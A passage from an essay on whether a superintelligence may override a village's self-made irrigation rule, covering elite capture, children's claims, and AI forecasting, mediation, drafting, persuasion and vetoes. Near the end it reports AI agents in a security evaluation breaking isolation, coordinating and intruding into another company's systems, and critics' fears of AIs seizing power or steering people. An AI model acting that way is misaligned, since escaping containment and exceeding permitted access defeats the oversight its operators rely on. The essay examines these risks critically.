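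The threshold view does badly here because it would have the superintelligence let one community halve another's harvest, since nobody downstream starves on 40 sacks. Weighing does better, but only because the upper village is small. Even in plain sacks, the two villages together lose 4,000, which is more than the 2,500 that self-rule is worth upstream. But each upstream household gains the equivalent of 5 sacks overall by keeping its own rule, so the gains of an upstream town with more than 400 households would outweigh the lower village's entire loss.

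Almost any use of a river leaves less for somebody else, so the lower village has a right to a fair share of the water, not to all it would like. Neither village can settle the shares alone. Elinor Ostrom's *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons* lists this among the limits of small self-governing groups. A group that controls only part of a large resource has no reason to hold back if it can't stop outsiders from taking what it leaves.

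Ostrom's example of a better arrangement is the lobster fishery in Maine. The fishermen of each harbour form a "harbor gang" with its own territory and customs, and outsiders who set traps there risk having them destroyed. The gangs decide who may fish, while state law protects breeding lobsters along the whole coast. When stocks were very low in the late 1920s and many areas were ignoring the rules, the state supported local enforcement and even threatened to close the fishery. By the late 1930s most fishermen were following the rules again and stocks had recovered.

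Ostrom also describes the salmon fisheries of Washington State. In the mid-1970s, a court upheld the treaty right of Indian tribes to half the fish that passed through their usual fishing areas. The state then had to manage the salmon jointly with 21 tribes. She thinks the state's involvement made it "safe" for each local group to conserve fish, because the group knew others were doing so too.

These cases suggest that the superintelligence should protect the lower village without making the rules for both. It could hold the upper village to a provisional share of the river until the two villages had a joint body to settle the matter. In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposes a similar division of labour among AI systems, in which each system looks after one place and a larger one steps in only when the smaller one can't solve a problem. If the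 two villages already had a working river council, the superintelligence would not need to step in.

### Two lives a year

A local rule that causes some deaths may still deserve deference, because communities accept some risk of death for many things they value. Fishing crews go out in winter, and hill towns keep their steep roads. The flood rule is much more dangerous than most of the risks they accept. If the village has 500 people, two additional deaths a year give each of them a 1 in 250 chance of dying because of the rule each year, and about a 15 percent chance over 40 years.

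On the weighing view, the village would be giving up two lives a year for self-rule that it values at 2,500 sacks. Deferring would make sense only if a life were worth less than 1,250 sacks, about what sixteen households harvest in a year, and hardly anyone would value a neighbour's life so low.

A minimum needs to limit the risk of death as well as rule out hunger and other visible hardship. If it covered only visible hardship, it would allow a rule that kills two people whom nobody can name in advance. But it can't rule out every avoidable death, because then no community could run a road or a fishing boat. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 a year, for example, the flood rule's risk would be 40 times the limit.

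The jurisdiction view gives the flood rule its best defence, because adults may accept danger for themselves. But floods also kill people who voted against the rule. If a quarter of the villagers are children, the rule would also lead to the death of one child every two years, on average. The defence would work for the few villages where all the adults had agreed to the risk and moved the children to higher ground.

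### Who made the rule

The village's households may not have had an equal say in the rotation, although the discussion so far has treated the village as a single decision-maker. The ten hungry households may have sandy fields and have lost a fair vote. They may also belong to a despised caste that can't attend the meeting, or be tenants who are afraid to contradict the landowner who wrote the rule. If a superintelligence left the landowner's rule in force, it would be deferring to him rather than to the village as a whole. His tenants already live under a rule imposed by someone who cares less about them than the superintelligence does.

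Elinor Ostrom warned that self-organised groups can become small-scale tyrannies. In some, she writes, a leader or "power elite" changes rules only to its own advantage. Others exclude people for reasons unrelated to their legal rights or trustworthiness. She wanted larger governments to protect all citizens' rights and oversee how smaller ones use their authority, so she can't have thought that a community should always have the last word.

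Tocqueville's admiration for the township had limits too. McGinnis and Ostrom list majority tyranny, slavery and racial prejudice among the conditions he thought threatened American democracy. They add that majority tyranny becomes a danger when officials can act in the name of "the People" while pursuing their own advantage as a ruling elite.

Slavery is the clearest case. The slaveholders of a county could hold orderly meetings, argue in good faith and write a slave code together, while the people they enslaved were subject to it but had no say in it. On a jurisdiction view that recognises everyone's rights, the slaveholders have no authority to make such a code, and any decent minimum standard would rule it out. On the weighing view, the code is wrong only if its harm exceeds what the slaveholders gain from ruling themselves. It almost certainly does, but whether the code is wrong shouldn't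 depend on that comparison.

### How often local elites take over

Elite capture occurs when powerful local people turn public benefits or decisions to their own advantage. Persha and Andersson (2014), in *Elite Capture Risk and Mitigation in Decentralized Forest Governance Regimes*, noted that there was little evidence on whether decentralisation promotes it.

Alatas and colleagues surveyed nearly 4,000 households in 400 Indonesian villages. Among people with similar levels of consumption, formal leaders and their relatives were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have free health insurance meant for the poor, and 5 points more likely to have received a cash grant. Informal leaders (such as teachers and religious figures) and their relatives were less likely than others to receive these benefits.

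For a new cash programme, the researchers had half of the villages choose the recipients at a meeting. They randomly varied whether the whole community or only local leaders were invited. Leaders' families gained no advantage from either kind of meeting. Across four programmes, ending capture by formal leaders would have moved the total benefit only about half a percentage point closer to its maximum, while better data on who was poor would have moved it between 7 and 17 points closer.

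This is reassuring about the leaders of Indonesian villages, but they were choosing recipients for programmes that a national government had designed and paid for. A landowner who writes a water rule may have more to gain and nobody above him to check what he writes. Averages can also hide severe losses, since half a percentage point of total benefit might be everything to ten households that miss out.

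Ribot, writing about democratic decentralisation, warns that giving powers to customary authorities or interest groups, with no representative body over them, may strengthen autocracy. He writes that "Pluralism without representation favors the most organized and powerful groups". The World Bank (2012) reviewed participatory projects that it and other donors had supported, and concluded that such projects can't replace a weak state and need strong central support to work. These are reasons for a superintelligence to monitor village government, but they don't show that it should write the village's rules.

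### Leaving, speaking up and agreeing

Ostrom thought local tyranny was worse where leaving was harder. A chess club's members can walk out, so a superintelligence can safely leave even a badly run club alone. A farmer who leaves her village loses her field. Suppose a household that gets 30 sacks of grain a year could get 50 in another village, but would have to abandon a house worth 100 sacks. It would take five years to make up the loss, and a family that is short of food can't wait that long.

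If the superintelligence offered to pay for the move and the family still stayed, that would be some evidence that the family accepted the rule. But the majority might be glad to see an unpopular family go. A right to leave also may not help people who, like Martinez's children, want to be able to stay.

A chance to speak at the meeting may not change much either. In *Mobilization, Participatory Planning Institutions, and Elite Capture*, Sheely (2015) reports an experiment in rural Kenya in which an environmental organisation encouraged people to attend a local government planning meeting. Attendance rose a good deal, but the government was no more likely to adopt the projects that the citizens or the organisation wanted. Sheely concludes that elites can adapt their control to greater participation. Ten households in a hundred could also attend every meeting and lose every vote. (They might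 still obey the result, as outvoted students did in Gallier's experiment, but obeying a rule is not the same as consenting to it.)

Weaker members seem to need allies and some independent power. *Elite Capture and Forest Governance in India*, a dissertation, finds less capture where the state or other outsiders direct help to the poor, and where independent people or groups constantly challenge the elites' authority. Audrey Tang describes online consultations in Taiwan that reward proposals for winning support from opposing sides, with a larger bonus for reaching small groups. Such a system would serve the ten households better than one vote in a hundred, but their neighbours could still ignore them. They would be more dependably protected if they could block any rule that left them below 35 sacks.

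Consent by the worst-off could restore the case for deference. The ten households may have agreed to take the dry turn this year because a different ten will take it next year, and everyone stores grain. Each household then averages 80 sacks over ten years, and nobody goes hungry. But if they are tenants, they might have agreed because they feared eviction. The superintelligence could test this by guaranteeing them 35 sacks whatever they answered and asking them again. If they still supported the rotation, it would have little reason to overrule them for their own sake.

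Requiring their consent to the whole rotation would go too far, because any one household could refuse until the others gave it 120 sacks. They need a veto only over being left without enough to live on.

### What children are owed

Children can't leave, vote or agree to go hungry. At a minimum, they are owed enough food, protection from dangers such as the flood rule, and enough education to take part in the village's decisions or move away when they grow up. Their parents can't waive these claims, even by a unanimous vote.

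This doesn't mean that children are owed the best available rule. When every household has 80 sacks instead of 100, a child in the village is much like one whose parents chose satisfying work over better-paid work, and few people think the state should intervene in that family. The case would be different if the missing 20 sacks could have paid for secondary school. The children would then bear a loss that might last all their lives so that their parents could have the satisfaction of governing themselves.

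Children also need to be able to change the rule once they are adults, so a rule that keeps them out of the body that could change it deserves less deference than one that only reduces their grain harvest. Martinez's children could not vote on the membership rule when they grew up, because the rule denied them a vote. A villager who grows up with a wasteful rotation can argue against it every May.

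### Whether a wider gap in competence matters

A superintelligence would be far better than the villagers at foreseeing all these harms, but that does not seem, by itself, to weaken their claim to decide. Suppose the village is offered the same 100-sack schedule by a superintelligence and by an engineer who knows slightly more about canals than the villagers do. Each household would lose 20 sacks by refusing either offer, so it is hard to see why the superintelligence would have a better claim than the engineer to overrule the village.

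A superintelligence with a perfect record might deserve more trust than an engineer. Farmers who doubt the engineer's forecast may just be cautious, but they would probably be wrong to doubt the superintelligence's. Its record makes it more certain that the village would lose by rejecting the schedule. That gives the village a stronger reason to accept the schedule, but it doesn't give anyone else the right to impose it.

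The villagers' competence matters. They might meet Estlund's threshold of competence for running a canal but fall below it on an unfamiliar problem, such as a chemical in the river that they can't detect and whose effects they can't follow. Their refusal of help would then carry less weight, much like a young child's refusal of medicine.

A wider gap usually also means a larger loss. Suppose the superintelligence keeps improving, so that its schedule would yield 110 sacks and later 150, while the rotation still yields 80. If each household would still give up only 25 sacks for self-rule, a superintelligence that simply compared sacks would take over once its schedule yielded more than 105. The villagers would lose their rule even though they managed the canal as well as ever. Other communities would lose theirs in the same way, unless they valued self-rule more than any amount of extra grain.

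This is a serious objection to weighing, but it doesn't apply to a jurisdiction view. It applies to a threshold view only if the minimum rises with what is possible, and for some things the minimum should rise. A village that lost children to diphtheria in 1850 was unlucky, but a village that refused the vaccine today would be failing its children. As the superintelligence finds new ways to keep children alive, the village may owe them more, even if its adults remain free to refuse a bigger harvest for themselves.

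## What a superintelligence may do short of imposing its rules

Even if a superintelligence has no right to replace the villagers' rotation with its own schedule, it could still advise them, help them settle their disagreements, or write a rule for them to vote on. The table lists the options from least to most involvement.

| The superintelligence | Example | What the villagers still do |
|---|---|---|
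| Stays silent | Nobody hears about the better schedule | Everything |
| Answers questions | It tells a farmer how fast sandy soil dries | Choose the questions, write the rule, adopt it |
| Forecasts | It estimates the harvest under each proposal | Write the proposals and choose one |
| Mediates | It suggests wording that both ends of the canal might accept | Give their opinions, criticise the wording, adopt the rule |
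| Drafts | It puts a complete schedule to the May meeting | Amend, adopt or reject it |
| Vetoes | It blocks a rule that would leave a household hungry | Make any other rule |
| Replaces | It puts its own schedule into force | Obey |

The villagers mostly do less of the rule-making as the superintelligence gets more involved, but the veto is an exception. If the superintelligence blocks one rule in thirty years, the villagers do far more of the work than if they adopt its draft every May, but a veto gives it a power over them that a draft doesn't.

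### Silence and answers to questions

If the superintelligence says nothing, the villagers do all the work of making their rules, but they don't become better authors of them, because they can't reject a schedule they have never heard of. Saying nothing would also be callous if the superintelligence knew that the headworks would give way next spring.

The best reason for a superintelligence to stay silent is that the villagers ask it to. They might want to argue about the turns for an evening before hearing any advice, because a good suggestion that comes early can stop them from looking for others.

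Answering the villagers' questions gives them knowledge and lets them decide what they want to know, but how much it improves the rule depends on what they ask. If a farmer's field runs dry because of a leak, but she thinks somebody is stealing water, she will ask who the thief is. A decent adviser would mention the leak, and it would be silly to object that this goes slightly beyond answering her question.

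If somebody asks the superintelligence what rule the village should have, a full and honest answer is the schedule it designed. Giving that answer means drafting the village's rule, although at the villagers' request, so the limit no longer applies.

### Forecasting what a rule would do

Suppose a farmer proposes an extra hour for the sandy fields, and the superintelligence estimates that this would raise the average harvest from 80 sacks to 84. Somebody else suggests swapping two turns, which would bring it to 87. Over several seasons, the village might get most of the way to 100 sacks through changes the villagers thought of themselves. Forecasting could therefore raise the harvest nearly as much as a draft by the superintelligence would, while leaving the villagers much more of the say in writing their rules.

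Forecasting works less well if the villagers merely try variations until the forecast number of sacks goes up, because they would end up with a good rule that none of them understood. The superintelligence could help by explaining why each change made a difference. It should also forecast whatever else the meeting cares about, such as how many people would have to get up at night, since forecasting only sacks encourages people to ignore everything else.

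There is some evidence that AI can predict how people will behave under a rule nobody has tried. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) recorded people playing a game about a shared resource and trained neural networks to imitate them. The researchers then invented a rule that was not in the training data and tested it on these virtual players. The results closely matched those of people who later played under the same rule. But the game had four players and one kind of decision, so this accuracy may not carry over to a village of a hundred households with long memories.

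Researchers can also build communities of AI agents that govern themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents sharing a fishery discussed possible laws, wrote them as short computer programs, voted, and lived under the results. Self-governance raised the rate at which communities survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when scarcity was severe enough to be fatal. A superintelligence might test a village's proposals on similar agents, although it would first have to show that they behaved like the villagers.

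A forecast of human behaviour, unlike a forecast of rain, can change what it predicts. Many farmers will wait their turn only if they expect their neighbours to. If the superintelligence announces that 60 households will obey a proposed rule, some of those 60 may decide not to, making the forecast false. A more hopeful forecast might persuade enough households to obey that it comes true. The superintelligence can therefore affect which rules succeed by publishing its forecasts, and it should probably tell the villagers this too.

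### Mediating between neighbours

A mediator looks for something that people who disagree can all accept. Google DeepMind built an AI system to do this, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports how it performed with 5,734 participants.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes the procedure. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements, for example 32, that might express the group's common ground. A second model uses each member's paragraph to predict how that member would rank the drafts. The system counts the predicted rankings as ballots and shows the group the winner or a few of the leading drafts. The members rank what they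 see and criticise the top-ranked statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new set. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56 percent of cases, a modest lead. Groups disagreed less after a mediated discussion, but not after a discussion without a mediator. Once members had made their criticisms, the AI's statements gave minority views somewhat more weight than their numbers would justify.

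For a village, the main benefit would be finding an agreement nobody had thought of. If the farmers are deadlocked over watering at night, a mediator might notice that most of them would accept it as long as parents of small children were exempt.

The drawback is that the villagers no longer write the words, and they never see most of the drafts because a simulated vote has already eliminated them. This matters most for people whom the second model misreads. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to explain their views. A draft that a farmer of few words would have preferred could be eliminated before the villagers vote. Showing the meeting more of the drafts would reduce this danger but make the meeting longer.

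*Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. A village has particular reason to care about this. When a mother tells the meeting that she can't leave her children alone at midnight, her neighbours learn something about her as well as her position. If they read a summary instead, they may agree sooner but know each other less well. The mediator would do less harm if it started after people had talked.

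A statement of common ground is also not yet a rule. Everybody might approve of "Night turns should be shared fairly" because it leaves open who takes the Tuesday night turn.

### Drafting a rule for a vote

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) reports the earliest good test of an AI-designed rule. In each round of the game, one player received 10 coins and the other three all received the same number as one another, from 2 to 10. Everyone decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent. A rule then divided the fund among the players.

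The researchers wanted a rule that people would vote for. They trained neural networks to play and vote like people, and let an AI try out rules on them until it found one that won their votes. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, and voted on which to use for a final set of rounds. (The vote worked as a lottery. If three of the four players chose a rule, it had a 75 percent chance of applying.)

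The AI's rule won 66.2 percent of the votes against equal shares for everyone, and 60.8 percent against a rule that gave each player back her own contribution plus the growth on it. It won 54.5 percent against the strongest alternative, which paid players according to the fraction of their own coins they had put in, so that 2 coins out of 4 counted as much as 5 out of 10. In the most unequal groups, it won only 47.4 percent against that alternative, a difference from half that could be chance. The AI's rule was a stricter version of the same idea. It also took into account what players started with, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half of their coins.

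The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund themselves, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The AI's rule won 63.3 percent of the votes against them.

This shows that people may prefer a rule written by an AI to one written by a person, but not that they prefer it to a rule of their own. The referees were outsiders to the groups they served, and the players could not discuss the rules or propose changes. The players knew the two rules only as "referee A" and "referee B", so they were judging the rules and not who wrote them. Villagers would know who had written their schedule, and might care.

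Another result shows that the first AI needed data about how people behave. The researchers trained a second AI on imaginary players who cared only about maximising their own winnings. In unequal groups, its rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57.2 percent of the real players preferred the rule based on human behaviour. But supplying data doesn't make people authors of a rule, just as the soil affects which schedule is best without helping to write it.

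Koster and colleagues' 2025 study is closer to the canal problem, because its players could use up the resource. A pool began with 200 units. In each round, a rule allotted units to four players, who kept some and gave back the rest. Whatever they gave back grew by 40 percent, up to the limit of 200. Equal allotments usually emptied the pool. Allotting units in proportion to what each player had last given back kept more games going. But under that rule, a player who gave back nothing in one round received nothing in any later round, and no game ended with all four players still taking part.

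An AI trained to maximise the players' total earnings found a rule that earned them about 150 percent more than the best of these simple rules. Under this rule, players who gave nothing back were cut off, usually for one to five rounds, and then offered a generous allotment to draw them back in.

Nobody could easily explain this rule, because it existed only as a neural network. The researchers studied what it did and wrote a plain rule that imitated it. A fraction of the pool goes out in equal shares, and the rest in proportion to what players last gave back:

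equal fraction = (pool / 200)²²

When the pool is full, everyone gets the same amount. At 190 units, about a third of the pool is shared equally, and at 180 about a tenth. A village could express the same idea by saying that everyone gets an equal turn when there is plenty of water, and that those who did their share of the repairs come first when there isn't.

The plain rule earned players about as much as the AI's did. The researchers then retrained the AI, and its new rule earned players more than the plain one, but spread the money less equally. The players still preferred the plain rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand, and they would rather have played under it again. Their reason is unclear, because the researchers had explained the plain rule to its players but told the AI's players only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Players may have liked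 the explanation, the equality, or both.

Either way, the study suggests that a superintelligence should offer the farmers a schedule they can understand as well as a higher-yielding one that they can't. If the first would yield 95 sacks a year and the second 100, farmers who chose the first would give up five sacks a year but have a rule that they could argue about and amend next May. Koster and colleagues see a similar role for their own method, "informing, rather than replacing" the people who make policy, and in 2022 they had already denied that their results supported "AI government".

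An AI can also use a rule to teach people something without telling them. According to *Deep mechanism design*, when all the players in the 2022 game started with the same number of coins, the AI overpaid them for contributing, presumably so that they would learn sooner that contributing was worthwhile. Players in a short game have little reason to object to this, but farmers might want to know if their schedule was also meant to teach them something.

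### A village that always says yes

Suppose the superintelligence drafts a new schedule every spring and the village adopts it each time for twenty years. We can't tell from the record alone whether the villagers are still making their own rules. A woman who always takes her doctor's advice may have thought about it each time. The answer depends on whether the villagers' vote is a response to what is in the draft. If they would have rejected a bad schedule, their judgement is part of the reason the good ones are in force, but not if they would have adopted anything.

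The village could test whether its people are reviewing the superintelligence's drafts or only signing them. With the meeting's agreement, the superintelligence could plant a mistake in some drafts, such as giving two neighbours the same gate at the same hour, and reveal it after the vote but before the schedule took effect. The villagers could be fairly sure they were reviewing their rules if they caught eight mistakes in ten, and would know they were not if they caught none.

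Villagers will catch obvious mistakes more easily than subtle ones, and a superintelligence's real mistakes would probably be subtle, so the villagers might want another AI to check the drafts. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, which is about rules for AI agents, recommends separating those who produce work from those who evaluate it. It also recommends choosing evaluators with different operators and, where possible, different underlying models, so that they are less likely to share errors. By the same reasoning, the superintelligence that wrote the schedule shouldn't be the only one to forecast how the schedule and the rotation compare.

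It would also help to offer drafts with different aims. One might give the largest harvest, another the most free evenings, and a third the best protection for the tail fields in a dry year. To choose among them, the villagers would have to judge what the village wants, which is hard to do with a single draft that is slightly better than last year's in every way.

Some villages may knowingly choose to hand the job over. In the Ostroms' terms, they would give up the collective choice of a water rule and keep the constitutional choice of who makes it. The decision to delegate the schedule would still be their own, as when a town hires an engineer. *Self-governing systems* (2025), which considers communities where AI takes on advisory, supervisory and administrative roles, says that people's consent to such arrangements should be legitimate, informed and revocable. One of its examples is an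 eco-village whose residents set the goals for sharing energy and water, while AI manages the flows and recommends changes to the policy.

The hardest part of consent is keeping it revocable. After twenty years of delegation, the villagers may still have the right to take scheduling back but no longer know how to do it. They could have every schedule expire in May and return to the old rotation unless the meeting renews it. That would work only if enough people had kept practicing how to run the rotation.

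A village loses authorship of its rule gradually. The village has probably gone too far when nobody at the meeting could explain why this year's schedule is better than last year's, or would notice if it were worse.

### Whether advice leaves the choice with the village

All of this assumes that the villagers make up their own minds after hearing the superintelligence. Today's AI is already better at changing people's minds than the best human persuaders researchers have tested. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to persuade members of the public in typed conversations, mostly about British policy issues. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed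 for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to groups of humans. If the village stood at 60 to 40 against the designed schedule, and the superintelligence talked to every household and won over opponents at the AI's rate, the schedule would win by about 69 to 31. A skilled human advocate would also have won, with 54 to 60 percent of the vote, so one-sided persuasion can reverse a vote whether an AI or a human does it. Farmers might be harder to persuade than these figures suggest, because they know their canal and would hear from neighbours on the other side. The AI's lead over humans was smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

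People who are persuaded still make their own decisions. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If a farmer changes her vote because she now understands how the schedule treats sandy soil, she is still helping to make the rules, and she is better informed.

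Hackenburg and colleagues' results, however, raise doubt about whether people can inspect an AI's arguments. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. A conversation with the AI contained about 37 checkable claims. The more such claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

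When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than debaters who had since had about eight hours of coaching. As a simple safeguard, a superintelligence could advise the village slowly, in messages of ordinary length, with time between them for people to check a claim or ask a neighbour. It would win fewer votes, but the villagers who voted its way would be relying more on their own judgement.

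If the village voted on the schedule some months after hearing the case for it, and perhaps again a year later, it would also rely less on the impression left by one good conversation. When the researchers contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

People also behave differently when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people regard an AI's position as fixed, so they see no point in disputing it. Villagers might therefore not raise objections that would have improved the draft.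 The superintelligence might encourage argument by publishing a list of the changes it had made in response to farmers' objections.

Covert persuasion has so far changed opinions much less than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. For eight weeks, one version argued against its user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without disclosing that purpose. It moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

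The researchers conclude that experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people to sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no real-world sign of the powers that AI shows in studies. But a village that asks a superintelligence for advice has chosen to sit through the argument, and that is when AI persuades best. The weak result for stealth also comes from a present-day chatbot that had to wait for one topic to come up, so it is little evidence about a superintelligence that could arrange who sits together at weddings.

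Telling people that a chatbot is set up to persuade them gives them some protection. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers told some participants this before a conversation and showed them the chatbot's exact instructions. This reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 British policy issues tested. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a more general warning that people can set up chatbots to persuade, so the information may be biased or selective. This also made participants harder to persuade.

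A warning applies to good advice as well as bad, so the villagers might turn down a schedule they would have been glad to have. That risk seems acceptable when they can change their minds next May, but less acceptable when the advice is to leave before a flood.

The superintelligence also shouldn't help only one side. If a rich landowner could have it write his speeches and his tenants couldn't, people at the meeting would hear his case argued much better than theirs. Giving everyone the same help would be fairer, but if they all used it, the superintelligence would write every speech.

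### Vetoes and trial periods

If a superintelligence only blocks rules that would leave someone without enough to eat, the villagers still write all the rules themselves, but the ordinary rotation keeps yielding 80 sacks.

A superintelligence can impose its own rules through repeated vetoes. If it rejects every proposal until the villagers put forward the schedule it prefers, it has imposed that schedule as surely as if it had seized the gates. For each veto, it should therefore have to name the household that would go hungry under the proposal, and a human court should be able to overrule it.

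For losses that fall on the village as a whole, a delay would be enough. The superintelligence could delay a new rule for a month and explain its objection before the meeting voted again. This would catch mistakes made in haste or ignorance while leaving the final decision to the village. It wouldn't protect a minority from neighbours who understood the harm and voted for the rule anyway, so the stronger veto would still be useful.

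Replacing the rule adds as many as 20 sacks, if people obey, but the villagers would have no part in making the new one. A superintelligence might try to soften this by imposing its schedule for one season and then letting the meeting decide whether to keep it. The villagers could then judge from experience, like the players who tried two rules before voting in 2022, but those players had agreed to try both. Asking for volunteers would be better because nobody would be overruled. If ten households on one branch of the canal were willing to try the schedule for a year, everyone could look at their fields in the autumn.

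### AI that looks after one place

These limits work only if the superintelligence keeps to them. Audrey Tang proposes local AI systems that would instead be limited from the start. Tang calls each one a "kami", after the Shinto spirits of particular places. The kami of a river would have no mandate over the forest. People would cap its resources, give it an expiry date, and require a fresh democratic decision before it took on anything new.

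Communities would also supply their own policies for an AI to apply ("bring your own policy"). Tang's example is gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies a code of conduct the community writes in plain language and can rewrite when its values change. With the canal, the villagers, rather than the AI, would write the rotation, and the AI would help run it. It would keep to the rotation in the hard case too, unless the villagers had asked it for something better.

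Critics who expect AI to become far more capable doubt that such limits would last. They argue that an AI that accepts limits is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, just as an unambitious person rarely ends up running a country. They expect that systems of many moderately capable AIs would either take power from people or learn to steer them as the AIs improved. Audrey Tang replies that we should shape the surroundings so that defending is easier than attacking, because then AIs that cooperate and stay within bounds could hold their own. Most of the difficulty is in creating those conditions.

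An incident in July 2026 gives the critics some support. According to *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, about 1,200 AI agents in an internal OpenAI security evaluation were supposed to work in isolation. They found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to learn about the evaluation. A thousand village kami might also start coordinating, even though their designers would intend them to stay separate.

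The same work proposes that people keep authority over the purposes and acceptable risks of AI institutions and let the agents decide how to pursue those purposes. This suits a laboratory better than a village. If a village meeting left all the means to its kami, people would no longer have arguments like the one about night watering, in which they discover their aims.

An AI steward can also apply a community's own policy too faithfully. One critic imagines a community whose AI keeps everyone committed to appalling cruelty, and asks whether other AIs may intervene, and how much their values would have to differ from that community's before they could. The principle that each AI should look after its own place doesn't settle this, since both intervening and staying out would be somebody's local policy. The answer has to come from outside the community, for instance from a minimum that many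 communities have agreed everyone is owed.
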